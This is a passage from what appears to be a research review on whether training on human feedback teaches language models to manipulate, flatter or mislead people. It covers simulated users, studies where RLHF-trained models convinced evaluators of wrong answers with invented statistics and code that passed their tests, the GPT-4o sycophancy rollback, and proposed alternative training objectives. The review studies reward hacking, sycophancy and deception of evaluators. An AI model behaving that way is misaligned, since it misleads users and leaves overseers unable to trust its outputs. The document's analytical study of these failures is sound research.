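A sceptic can object that the researchers built the result into their simulation by putting in the rewards that the model then learned to obtain. The instructions for gameable users with a spending problem stated that they "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", and the simulated traveller's instructions stated that "the user doesn't like errors".

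Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it occurs. The result on targeting also means that only a few users need to give ratings that reward manipulation. People have ordinary reasons to do so. They like having their views confirmed, they give ratings before they know the consequences, and they cannot see everything a chatbot has done. A few may deliberately reward harm. Repeating the experiment with real users would be expensive and would raise ethical problems in conversations about drugs or violence.

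This is a good defence of what the experiment shows about training. The researchers chose what the users liked, but they did not program the model to sort users by favourite colour or to change tactics when a filter was applied. It was also not obvious in advance that a few rounds of ratings would overcome a model's safety training.

It is a weaker defence of the 2% figure, because the simulated gameable users were consistent and every conversation received a score. Real feedback is sparser and noisier. On Meta AI, for example, only about one reply in a thousand received a heart. If 2% of hearts came from gameable users, a million replies would yield about 20 hearts from them, scattered across all the subjects people discuss. A large service could still collect enough to learn from, but the simulation doesn't show how many it would need.

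*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found a much smaller effect in another experiment, where biased users made up 10% of the population. The model's deception rate rose from 26.94 to 30.51 with supervised fine-tuning, and from 27.93 to 31.10 with KTO, the method that Williams and colleagues used. These overall rates don't show whether the extra deception was aimed at the biased users, so they don't contradict the result on targeting. They do suggest that a biased minority need not make a model much more deceptive on average.

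Williams and colleagues also defended their simulations by pointing out that Wen and colleagues had observed similar effects in real people who judged from outside the conversation. They argued that such people should be harder to game than users, because the model has no information about them, so the human results probably underestimated the effect on real users.

### Wrong answers that convinced human evaluators

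Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only makes it appear better, using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension, the model saw a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

The reading model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. One copy was trained with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. The programming model was rewarded for code that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This stood in for human checking, because people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The test results had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

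The researchers then recruited 35 people through the freelance platform Upwork to judge the reading answers, and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
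|---|---|---|---|
| Change in evaluators' approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the new ones and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The error rate rose for most evaluators in each case (71%, 76% and 90%), not just for a few gullible ones, although the 90% figure comes from only ten students.

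Before RLHF, evaluators could often spot the reading model's wrong answers because it contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used selective quotations and invented statistics. The programs became harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests, and many faulty programs passed these. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version.

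Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method was almost perfect at finding bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from the model trained with RLHF.

Unlike the simulations, this study measured a change in real people's verdicts. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments, so they would have rejected the change if they had known about it. The link to the reward is less direct, because the evaluators' judgments were not used to train the model. Their approval matters here only because the reward resembled their judgment. To test whether the flawed reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues trained another version of the model with a reward for correctness. That version became more accurate, and when it was wrong it misled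 people far less often.

### A dispute over missing text

The reading results now look less reliable than they first did. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, that serious bugs explained much of the effect. Carroll also co-wrote the study with simulated users, so he is not hostile to the idea that models can learn to manipulate raters.

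The passages in QuALITY average about 5,000 tokens, but the model received only the first few hundred during training. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it answered no for 88.6% of the training set. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. The model could therefore usually only guess, and its reward did not depend on whether it guessed right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

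They then gave both the model and the general reward model the full passage. The longer input required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered, instead of answering first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study.

A control run by Chandna and colleagues complicates their explanation. When they kept the newer model and the new prompts but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they did not see reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy fell. Missing text alone therefore does not reproduce the original pattern. The control run does not rule out misleading answers, because a model that guesses can become more convincing without becoming less accurate. Only human evaluators could settle that, and Chandna and colleagues did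 not repeat the human study. They also tested only one of the three set-ups.

Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to represent raters who have no time to check a long document. They also described intentionality as a spectrum and stood by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

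The reply makes the experiment relevant to the narrower question of what happens when a model cannot find the right answer and the reward cannot check it. Training can then improve little except how convincing the answer sounds. This could matter for tasks too hard for raters to check. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice, and a developer who noticed that the model could not see the passage would normally fix the problem. The reading results are therefore poor evidence about RLHF on tasks where the model could learn to answer correctly.

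The programming results are more reliable. The training code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But most of the descriptions were intact, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Still, the result comes from ten students and one model with 7 billion parameters, which is too little evidence to support the claim by Williams and colleagues that the human study gives a conservative estimate for real users.

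Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They doubt only that this experiment shows how strongly that incentive affects models trained by ordinary RLHF with annotators.

### Training for sales, votes and engagement

More recently, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for customers, campaign statements for voters and social media posts for readers. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. Training then reinforced the message that the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

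Both methods usually made the messages more popular. With text feedback, for example, Qwen's posts beat the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table gives the share of messages that contained it before and after training with text feedback.

| Harmful content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91%, 1.27% | 2.28%, 2.60% |
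| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70%, 7.23% | 5.08%, 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69%, 29.87% | 23.02%, 24.97% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66%, 4.79% | 7.78%, 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60%, 1.86% | 0.98%, 1.37% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, although the models had instructions to remain truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

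Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. El and Zou report a 14% rise in misrepresentation for Llama, from about 23 of 1,024 pitches to about 27. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the sales figure comes from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The number of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose much more, from about 17 to about 49, while the number of Llama's fell.

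The results also depend on how the simulated people are described. When El and Zou used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still increased on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou tested one of their models, Llama, by asking real people to compare product descriptions it wrote before and after training. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is good evidence that a model can learn from a simulated audience how to appeal to a real one. But it doesn't show that deception made the descriptions appealing, because misrepresentation rose by only about a third of a percentage point, far too little to explain a lead of six points over an even split. Most of the gain must have come from something else,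 such as a livelier style.

The study provides weak evidence on whether training selected false claims because they persuaded people. The simulated customers saw only the messages, not the product descriptions, so they could not penalise false claims. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may penalise fabrications. Comparing the results with those from a second audience that could check the facts would show whether the false claims spread because they went unnoticed.

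The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues came closer to such a comparison, because it used customers' ratings from both before and after they learned more about their purchases. Real shoppers also re-rated the chatbots, but the ratings used in training were simulated.

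## Evidence from deployed assistants and their users

Users of deployed assistants have their own reasons for clicking thumbs-up, whereas simulated users reward whatever the researchers tell them to reward. But evidence from real products has a different weakness, because companies usually change several things at once and publish only part of what they know.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

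In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model sycophantic. The company explained the decision in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then at greater length on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides complimenting users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

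After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

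In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses, so the company thought the new signal had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A small change in how the reward signals are weighted can have this effect. The numbers in this example are invented, since OpenAI doesn't give the real weights in either of its accounts. Suppose the primary reward scores correcting the user's mistake 1 point above agreeing with it, while the thumbs signal scores agreeing 1.5 points above correcting. If the thumbs signal makes up 35% of the total, the combined reward is 0.125 points higher for correcting. At 45%, it is 0.125 points higher for agreeing. With an optimisation strength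 of 4 and a reference policy that agrees 40% of the time, training would reduce agreement to 29% in the first case and raise it to 52% in the second.

### Why OpenAI released the update anyway

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, also looked good. But the A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them.

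Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no deployment evaluation for it. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

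OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and offer some users an early trial. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback and to let users choose from several default personalities.

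### What the episode shows about cause

OpenAI did not report training a version with every change except the one that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Restoring the old model removed all the changes together, so it could not separate their effects. The episode is good evidence that the update as a whole made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but only suggestive evidence that users' ratings contributed.

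The two accounts also leave it unclear how new the use of these ratings was. In the first, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as part of how it normally shapes its models, while in the second it described an additional reward signal that came with this update. Both can be true if the company had previously used the ratings in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had included such a reward for the first time. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, he said that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

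The episode also does not show that ChatGPT changed what its users wanted. The new version was trained before the public used it, so its effects on the public cannot explain its training. Users may already have liked agreement, or agreeable replies may have briefly improved their mood before they clicked, and either would be enough to explain why training rewarded agreement. Users' later reactions also helped reveal the problem, which suggests that many of them did not want this behaviour once they had seen more of it. OpenAI drew on those later reactions when it decided to withdraw the update, whereas the thumbs signal had rewarded reactions to single replies.

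### How often conversations could disempower users

In *Who's in Charge?*, a much larger study of ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

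A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

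| Type of distortion | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or gives fabricated information | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user systematically hands moral judgment to the assistant | None detected |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. The most common type, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two each appeared in at least 0.01%. But at a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

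These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise. The model's ratings fell within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. For something this rare, even occasional mistakes about ordinary conversations could change the total considerably. Sharma and colleagues also could not see what users did after leaving a conversation, so they probably missed many cases of actual harm.

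Claude most often risked distorting a user's view of reality by validating what the user already believed. Outright fabrication was uncommon. In one group of conversations, users suspected that people were watching or persecuting them, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof. These users typically asked for confirmation, got it, and then made larger claims based on it. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot establish whether they would have been less convinced without Claude.

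### Why users might rate these conversations highly

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true of all three types and consistent across subjects.

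When there were signs of actual harm, users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted, or made value judgments, against their own values gave ratings well below average. This seems to be because users could not see that their beliefs were false but had discovered the other errors. (Unlike the December sample, this one contained some signs of distorted value judgments.)

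However, part of that difference may come from how the researchers identified harm. They treated grateful messages such as "you've opened my eyes" as one sign that a user had adopted a false belief, and grateful users tend to give good ratings. A common sign of distorted action was regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Checking the facts independently, or interviewing users some weeks later, would better test whether users rated harmful conversations well because they had not noticed the harm.

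The comparison also involves different people in different conversations. Someone who comes to Claude for reassurance may give a high rating whatever it replies. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the same users would have rated a less disempowering response.

The study suggests two explanations for the high ratings. Short-term ratings may conflict with people's long-term interests, or the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". The second is plausible, since people often let a doctor or a lawyer decide for them. The study does not treat deference as disempowerment in itself. If someone asks Claude to write a difficult message to their sister, sends it unchanged and remains glad they did, their thumbs-up accurately reflects what they wanted.

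A desire to defer explains some cases better than others. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me", so the delegation had failed by their own standards. Deference also does little to excuse false beliefs, because people who rely on someone else for facts normally want those facts to be true.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially from about June 2025. Changes in subject do not fully explain this, because the share also rose within the riskiest subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rise was gradual. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users may also complain about them less, so that personal conversations make up more of the feedback.

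### A preference model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless

Conversations that users like can affect training only if the reward favours them. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

The researchers had a Claude model write 3,600 conversations in which the next reply might be disempowering, for instance because the user asked what to do or wanted a claim confirmed. They kept the 360 most likely to draw such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each, and another model judged which were disempowering. The preference model selected the best of N responses. As N grew, the share of disempowering responses did not change substantially.

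In terms of reward tilt, the preference model ranked disempowering responses about as high as the others on average, so it neither reproduced nor corrected the lean towards disempowerment in users' ratings. The average might also combine opposite results on different prompts. If the model favoured disempowering responses on half the prompts and penalised them equally on the rest, the overall rate could stay flat while some kinds of user received worse advice.

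This experiment is more informative about training than the thumbs ratings are, because it compares responses to the same prompt. It does not support the idea that this preference model strongly rewards disempowerment. The experiment is limited because the prompts were synthetic and deliberately difficult, and the judge was noisy. The judge sometimes classified two responses with the same advice differently because only one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

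### Changes in what people believe

Randomised experiments can show whether an assistant changes its users, which none of the evidence above does. They have measured several kinds of change, only some of which would affect later ratings.

The clearest results are about people's beliefs. Besides the experiment in which 800 people discussed a conflict of their own, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* includes two in which participants imagined a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had supposedly done. The table gives the estimated effect of approval, in points on a seven-point scale.

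| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

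The effects were smaller but still present when people discussed their own lives. A warmer, more human tone made no significant difference to participants' belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends. Telling them that the reply came from an AI system rather than a person also made no significant difference to either, although they trusted the reply less when they thought a machine had written it.

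This is good evidence that approval from an assistant can change a person's judgment and get a better rating in the same conversation. It does not show that the change in judgment causes the better rating. People may like approval and rate the reply highly even if it doesn't change their opinion. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so the effects measure the difference between approval and disapproval, not the effect of approval alone.

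That difference matters when comparing these results with those of Conlon (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an experiment with 1,500 participants across 30 environments. Conlon found that sycophantic AI advice narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, contrary to the common fear that it drives people further towards what they were already inclined to do. The results were consistent with people learning something from the advice and allowing, on average, for its tendency to agree with them.

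The findings are compatible because approval can leave someone more confident than criticism would have, even when advice that mixes approval with information brings people's views closer together. But Conlon's result is a reason to doubt that sycophancy always makes people more extreme. The effect probably depends on how much useful information comes with the flattery, and advice about a private quarrel may contain little the user does not already know.

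### Changes in attachment and in whom people turn to

Longer studies have found that people become more willing to confide in an assistant after using it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days in a study run with OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI, a human or both to discuss personal issues.

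| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4%, 31.9% | 82.1%, 76.5% |

All three groups used ChatGPT daily, so familiarity with it does not explain why only two of them moved towards AI. The groups differed somewhat at the start, but the difference in AI preference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. A more serious limitation is that the researchers excluded many of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because they used ChatGPT too little or missed surveys. If certain kinds of people dropped out of the personal group, the comparison would be less reliable. The study also had no group without AI, and it measured whom people said they would turn to, not whom they actually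 turned to.

Shi and colleagues saw a similar shift after one five-minute conversation. In two experiments, with 944 people in the main analysis, they randomly assigned participants to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a stranger.

Much of this may be ordinary learning. Participants who talked to the AI found it considerably more supportive than they had expected, and someone who finds a service better than they thought has a good reason to choose it again. This is influence, but it is manipulation only if people would reject the change once they knew how it came about.

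*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tests more directly whether sycophancy causes such a shift, because its three-week experiment compared sycophantic and neutral versions of the same model. The shift towards the AI as a source of advice was small (0.19 standard deviations). Participants who used the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people, feel less understood by them or become less intellectually humble.

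Even the shift in advice-seeking may not reflect a change in preferences, because each week the researchers asked participants about the particular chatbot they were using. Someone who had always liked to feel understood would favour a chatbot that made them feel that way, without having changed. The difference appeared early and persisted, which fits a fixed preference at least as well as one that the chatbot gradually reshaped.

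In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied warmth instead of agreement. They altered the internal activity of a Llama model to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that sought a personal relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

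| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by and connected to it | +10.34 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.04 |
| Reliance on it | +2.71 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

Most of these effects were largest for a moderately warm version, and the warmest put some people off. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection. In a separate study of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once, these versions had no significant effect on people's intention, a month later, to seek AI companionship. Repeated use therefore seems to matter, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other.

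People can grow more attached to an AI even as they enjoy it less. About 23% of the participants became sadder about conversations ending while coming to like the AI less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

### Changes in how people rate

Influence can feed back into training only if it changes the ratings people give later. Kirk and colleagues come closest to measuring this, because their participants rated the AI after every conversation while its degree of warmth stayed the same. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the others. Helpfulness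 ratings did not change in this way.

So people's ratings of the same style can change with exposure, which is an assumption of the dynamic account. But the change was the opposite of the one in the feedback loop, where flattery makes users fonder of flattery. The change also supports Kirk and colleagues' criticism of training on first impressions, which would overstate how much people enjoy a warm manner in the long run. The warm versions still had higher average ratings over the month, so adding up every session's ratings would weaken the reward for warmth without reversing it.

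In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, participants' ratings of how understood they felt rose over three weeks with both the sycophantic and the neutral versions of the AI. They rose faster with the sycophantic version, although neither version remembered earlier conversations. No other rating rose, including how helpful the conversations were. A developer who asked users whether they felt understood would therefore see a growing advantage for sycophancy, but would not see it by asking about helpfulness.

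The experiments with strangers suggest another way a changed preference might affect ratings. Shi and colleagues asked people which partner they wanted before assigning one at random. People rated the AI's empathy above a human's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. When assessed by a language model, the AI's replies to the two groups showed no difference in empathy, so the difference in ratings probably came from the raters. Since a conversation with an AI also makes people more likely to want one next time, regular use could in principle raise an assistant's ratings even if its replies don't improve.

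That last step is still a conjecture. People who wanted an AI from the start may differ in many ways from people won over by a conversation, and the researchers did not bring the second group back to rate another conversation. Neither they nor Kirk and colleagues asked participants to judge the same replies before and after weeks of use, so a change in how people rate their own assistant could reflect boredom, better knowledge of what it can do, or a new standard for good replies.

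The choice of measure would also determine which of these changes a developer rewarded. In the four-week study, engagement ratings increasingly shifted away from the warm versions, but users of those versions were sadder at parting and wanted AI companionship more. Developers who replaced thumbs-up ratings with a measure of whether users come back could stop overvaluing first impressions but start rewarding attachment.

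## Changes to the objective meant to remove the incentive

Replacing thumbs-up ratings with a count of return visits changes which kinds of influence are rewarded, but some still are. Several research groups have therefore looked for objectives that don't reward influencing people, or that reward it only if those people want to be influenced that way.

Most of the proposed remedies try to break the second of the four links between a reward and manipulation, the one between a change in the rater and a higher reward. They also test whether that link exists. If a model stops misleading people once their false beliefs no longer raise its reward, training was probably rewarding those beliefs.

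### Four more objectives for people who change

Carroll and colleagues compared four objectives besides real-time, final, initial and myopic reward. Natural-shifts reward judges each step by the states the person would probably have been in if the system had done nothing:

E_π[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · Rₜ(θ) ]

Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in. Suppose Bob starts out influenced. Under initial reward, every showing of the conspiracy content scores 100, so the system never stops showing it. Natural-shifts reward uses influenced Bob's scores only for the first step, because he would be back in his natural state from the second step on if the system did nothing. Over three steps, the best policy shows the content once and then stops, for a total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. This advantage disappears if the system makes a new plan at every step. Bob is influenced at the start of each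 new plan, so influenced Bob's scores apply to its first step, and the system shows him the content again.

The natural-shifts reward also fails in the case of the would-be poet. Without the assistant he would stay ambitious, so this objective scores every step by his ambitious preferences, and the policy that scores best pushes him into a life he will dislike.

Constrained real-time reward forbids influence outright. It maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the natural course of the person's cognitive state unchanged:

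max E_π[ Σₜ Rₜ(θₜ) ], subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_H−1 | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H−1 | π_noop)

The drawback of this constraint is that inaction is the best policy in nearly all of the paper's examples. It would severely limit a chat assistant, because θ includes beliefs. The assistant could correct the spelling in Erin's complaint, but could not tell her about a guarantee she had never heard of if knowing about it would change how she rated later replies.

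Privileged reward judges every step from one chosen state, θ*:

E_π[ Σₜ Rₜ(θ*) ]

For Erin, θ* might be a calm and fully informed version of herself. The objective works well if developers choose the right state and accurately learn the scores she would give in it, but they can't ask a fully informed Erin for those scores. The objective can also push people away from the chosen state, as it does with the would-be poet if θ* is his ambitious self.

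### A veto for every self

The fourth objective, ParetoUD, allows influence when all of a person's possible selves would accept it. Let V_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when R_θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

V_θ(π) ≥ V_θ(π_noop) for every cognitive state θ the person could reach

ParetoUD chooses a policy that meets this condition and is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other qualifying policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

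The idea has a precedent in the ethics of nudging. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could produce that judgment, and suggested requiring people to approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues describe their condition as generalising Pettigrew's to many steps.

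In the paper's career-choice example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to choose either career, or leave Taylor undecided. The scores below are illustrative, but their order matches the paper's ranking of the options.

| | Staying stuck | Becoming a cook | Becoming a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor while stuck | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 4 |
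| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Every version of the person prefers either career to staying stuck, so both forms of persuasion qualify. The cook and the teacher disagree about which career is better, so neither option ranks above the other, and the system may choose either.

In Bob's case, the same rule permits only inaction. If the system shows him the content k times in H steps, natural Bob scores the whole interaction at

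10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k

Uninfluenced Bob scores inaction at 10H, so he vetoes any policy that shows him the content even once. Influenced Bob would much rather see it, but a self can only veto departures from inaction, not require them. Diana's trainer likewise has to leave her on the couch, because tired Diana vetoes every nudge.

One clear advantage of ParetoUD over real-time reward is that developers don't need a common scale for different selves, because each self compares only its own scores. If both selves prefer inaction by 5 points, the system does nothing, no matter how much higher one self's scores are overall.

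The table shows the best policy that the paper lists for each example. (In the clickbait example, ordinary news counts as inaction.)

| | Natural-shifts reward | Constrained real-time reward | ParetoUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Would-be poet | Push him into poetry | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Clickbait | Show clickbait | Show news | Show news |
| Diana | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
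| Man who drinks too little water | Make him anxious | Do nothing | Make him anxious |

The last row shows a weakness in ParetoUD, which gives every self a veto but does not guarantee that the person would accept becoming a different self. The man's original self approves of the result because he now drinks enough. His anxious self is unhappy with two units of water but would be unhappier with one. Both selves therefore prefer the policy that causes the anxiety. Neither compares being anxious with being calm, because reward functions in this model do not score a change of self.

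ParetoUD is also hard to use. Developers would need to know the scores of every state a person could reach, and a single extreme state could block almost everything. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning these scores from many people in different states, but they have not tried this with real people. They also expect ParetoUD to be among the hardest of the eight objectives to optimise.

### What inaction means for a chat assistant

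Three of these objectives depend on what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Social media researchers have used several baselines for this, including a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all. A chat assistant has no obvious baseline. It could stay silent, refuse to help, return a list of search results or hand over a blank form, and each would affect the user differently.

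The choice of baseline can decide whether a policy passes. Suppose Erin scores a soothing reply and a helpful one as before, and also scores two possible baselines.

| | Indignant Erin | Resigned Erin |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | 1 |
| Blank complaint form | 5 | 3 |
| Soothing reply | 2 | 9 |
| Help with the complaint | 7 | 4 |

ParetoUD compares each reply with inaction, so almost any reply looks acceptable if inaction is bad for the user. If inaction means silence, both of Erin's selves prefer a soothing reply, so ParetoUD allows the assistant to talk her out of complaining. If inaction means giving her a blank form, her indignant self rejects the soothing reply, and ParetoUD allows only help with the complaint.

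Standard RLHF already has a baseline, the reference policy, but the KL penalty only measures how far the model's text departs from that policy and doesn't measure how much the person has changed. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is particularly hard to define.

### Objectives that ignore the effect on the person

Another approach is to have a system plan as though it could not change the reward. In 2021 Tom Everitt and co-authors proposed an agent that scores its whole plan with the person's current reward function, then updates to the new function when it plans again. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is almost the same as using initial reward and resetting the starting point at every step.

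The fresh start helps the poet a little. The assistant encourages him while he is ambitious, but stops once he is a poet and dislikes it. He then returns to his old life and ambition, and the assistant encourages him again. The fresh start helps Bob less because, if he is already influenced, every new plan uses influenced Bob's scores, so the content continues.

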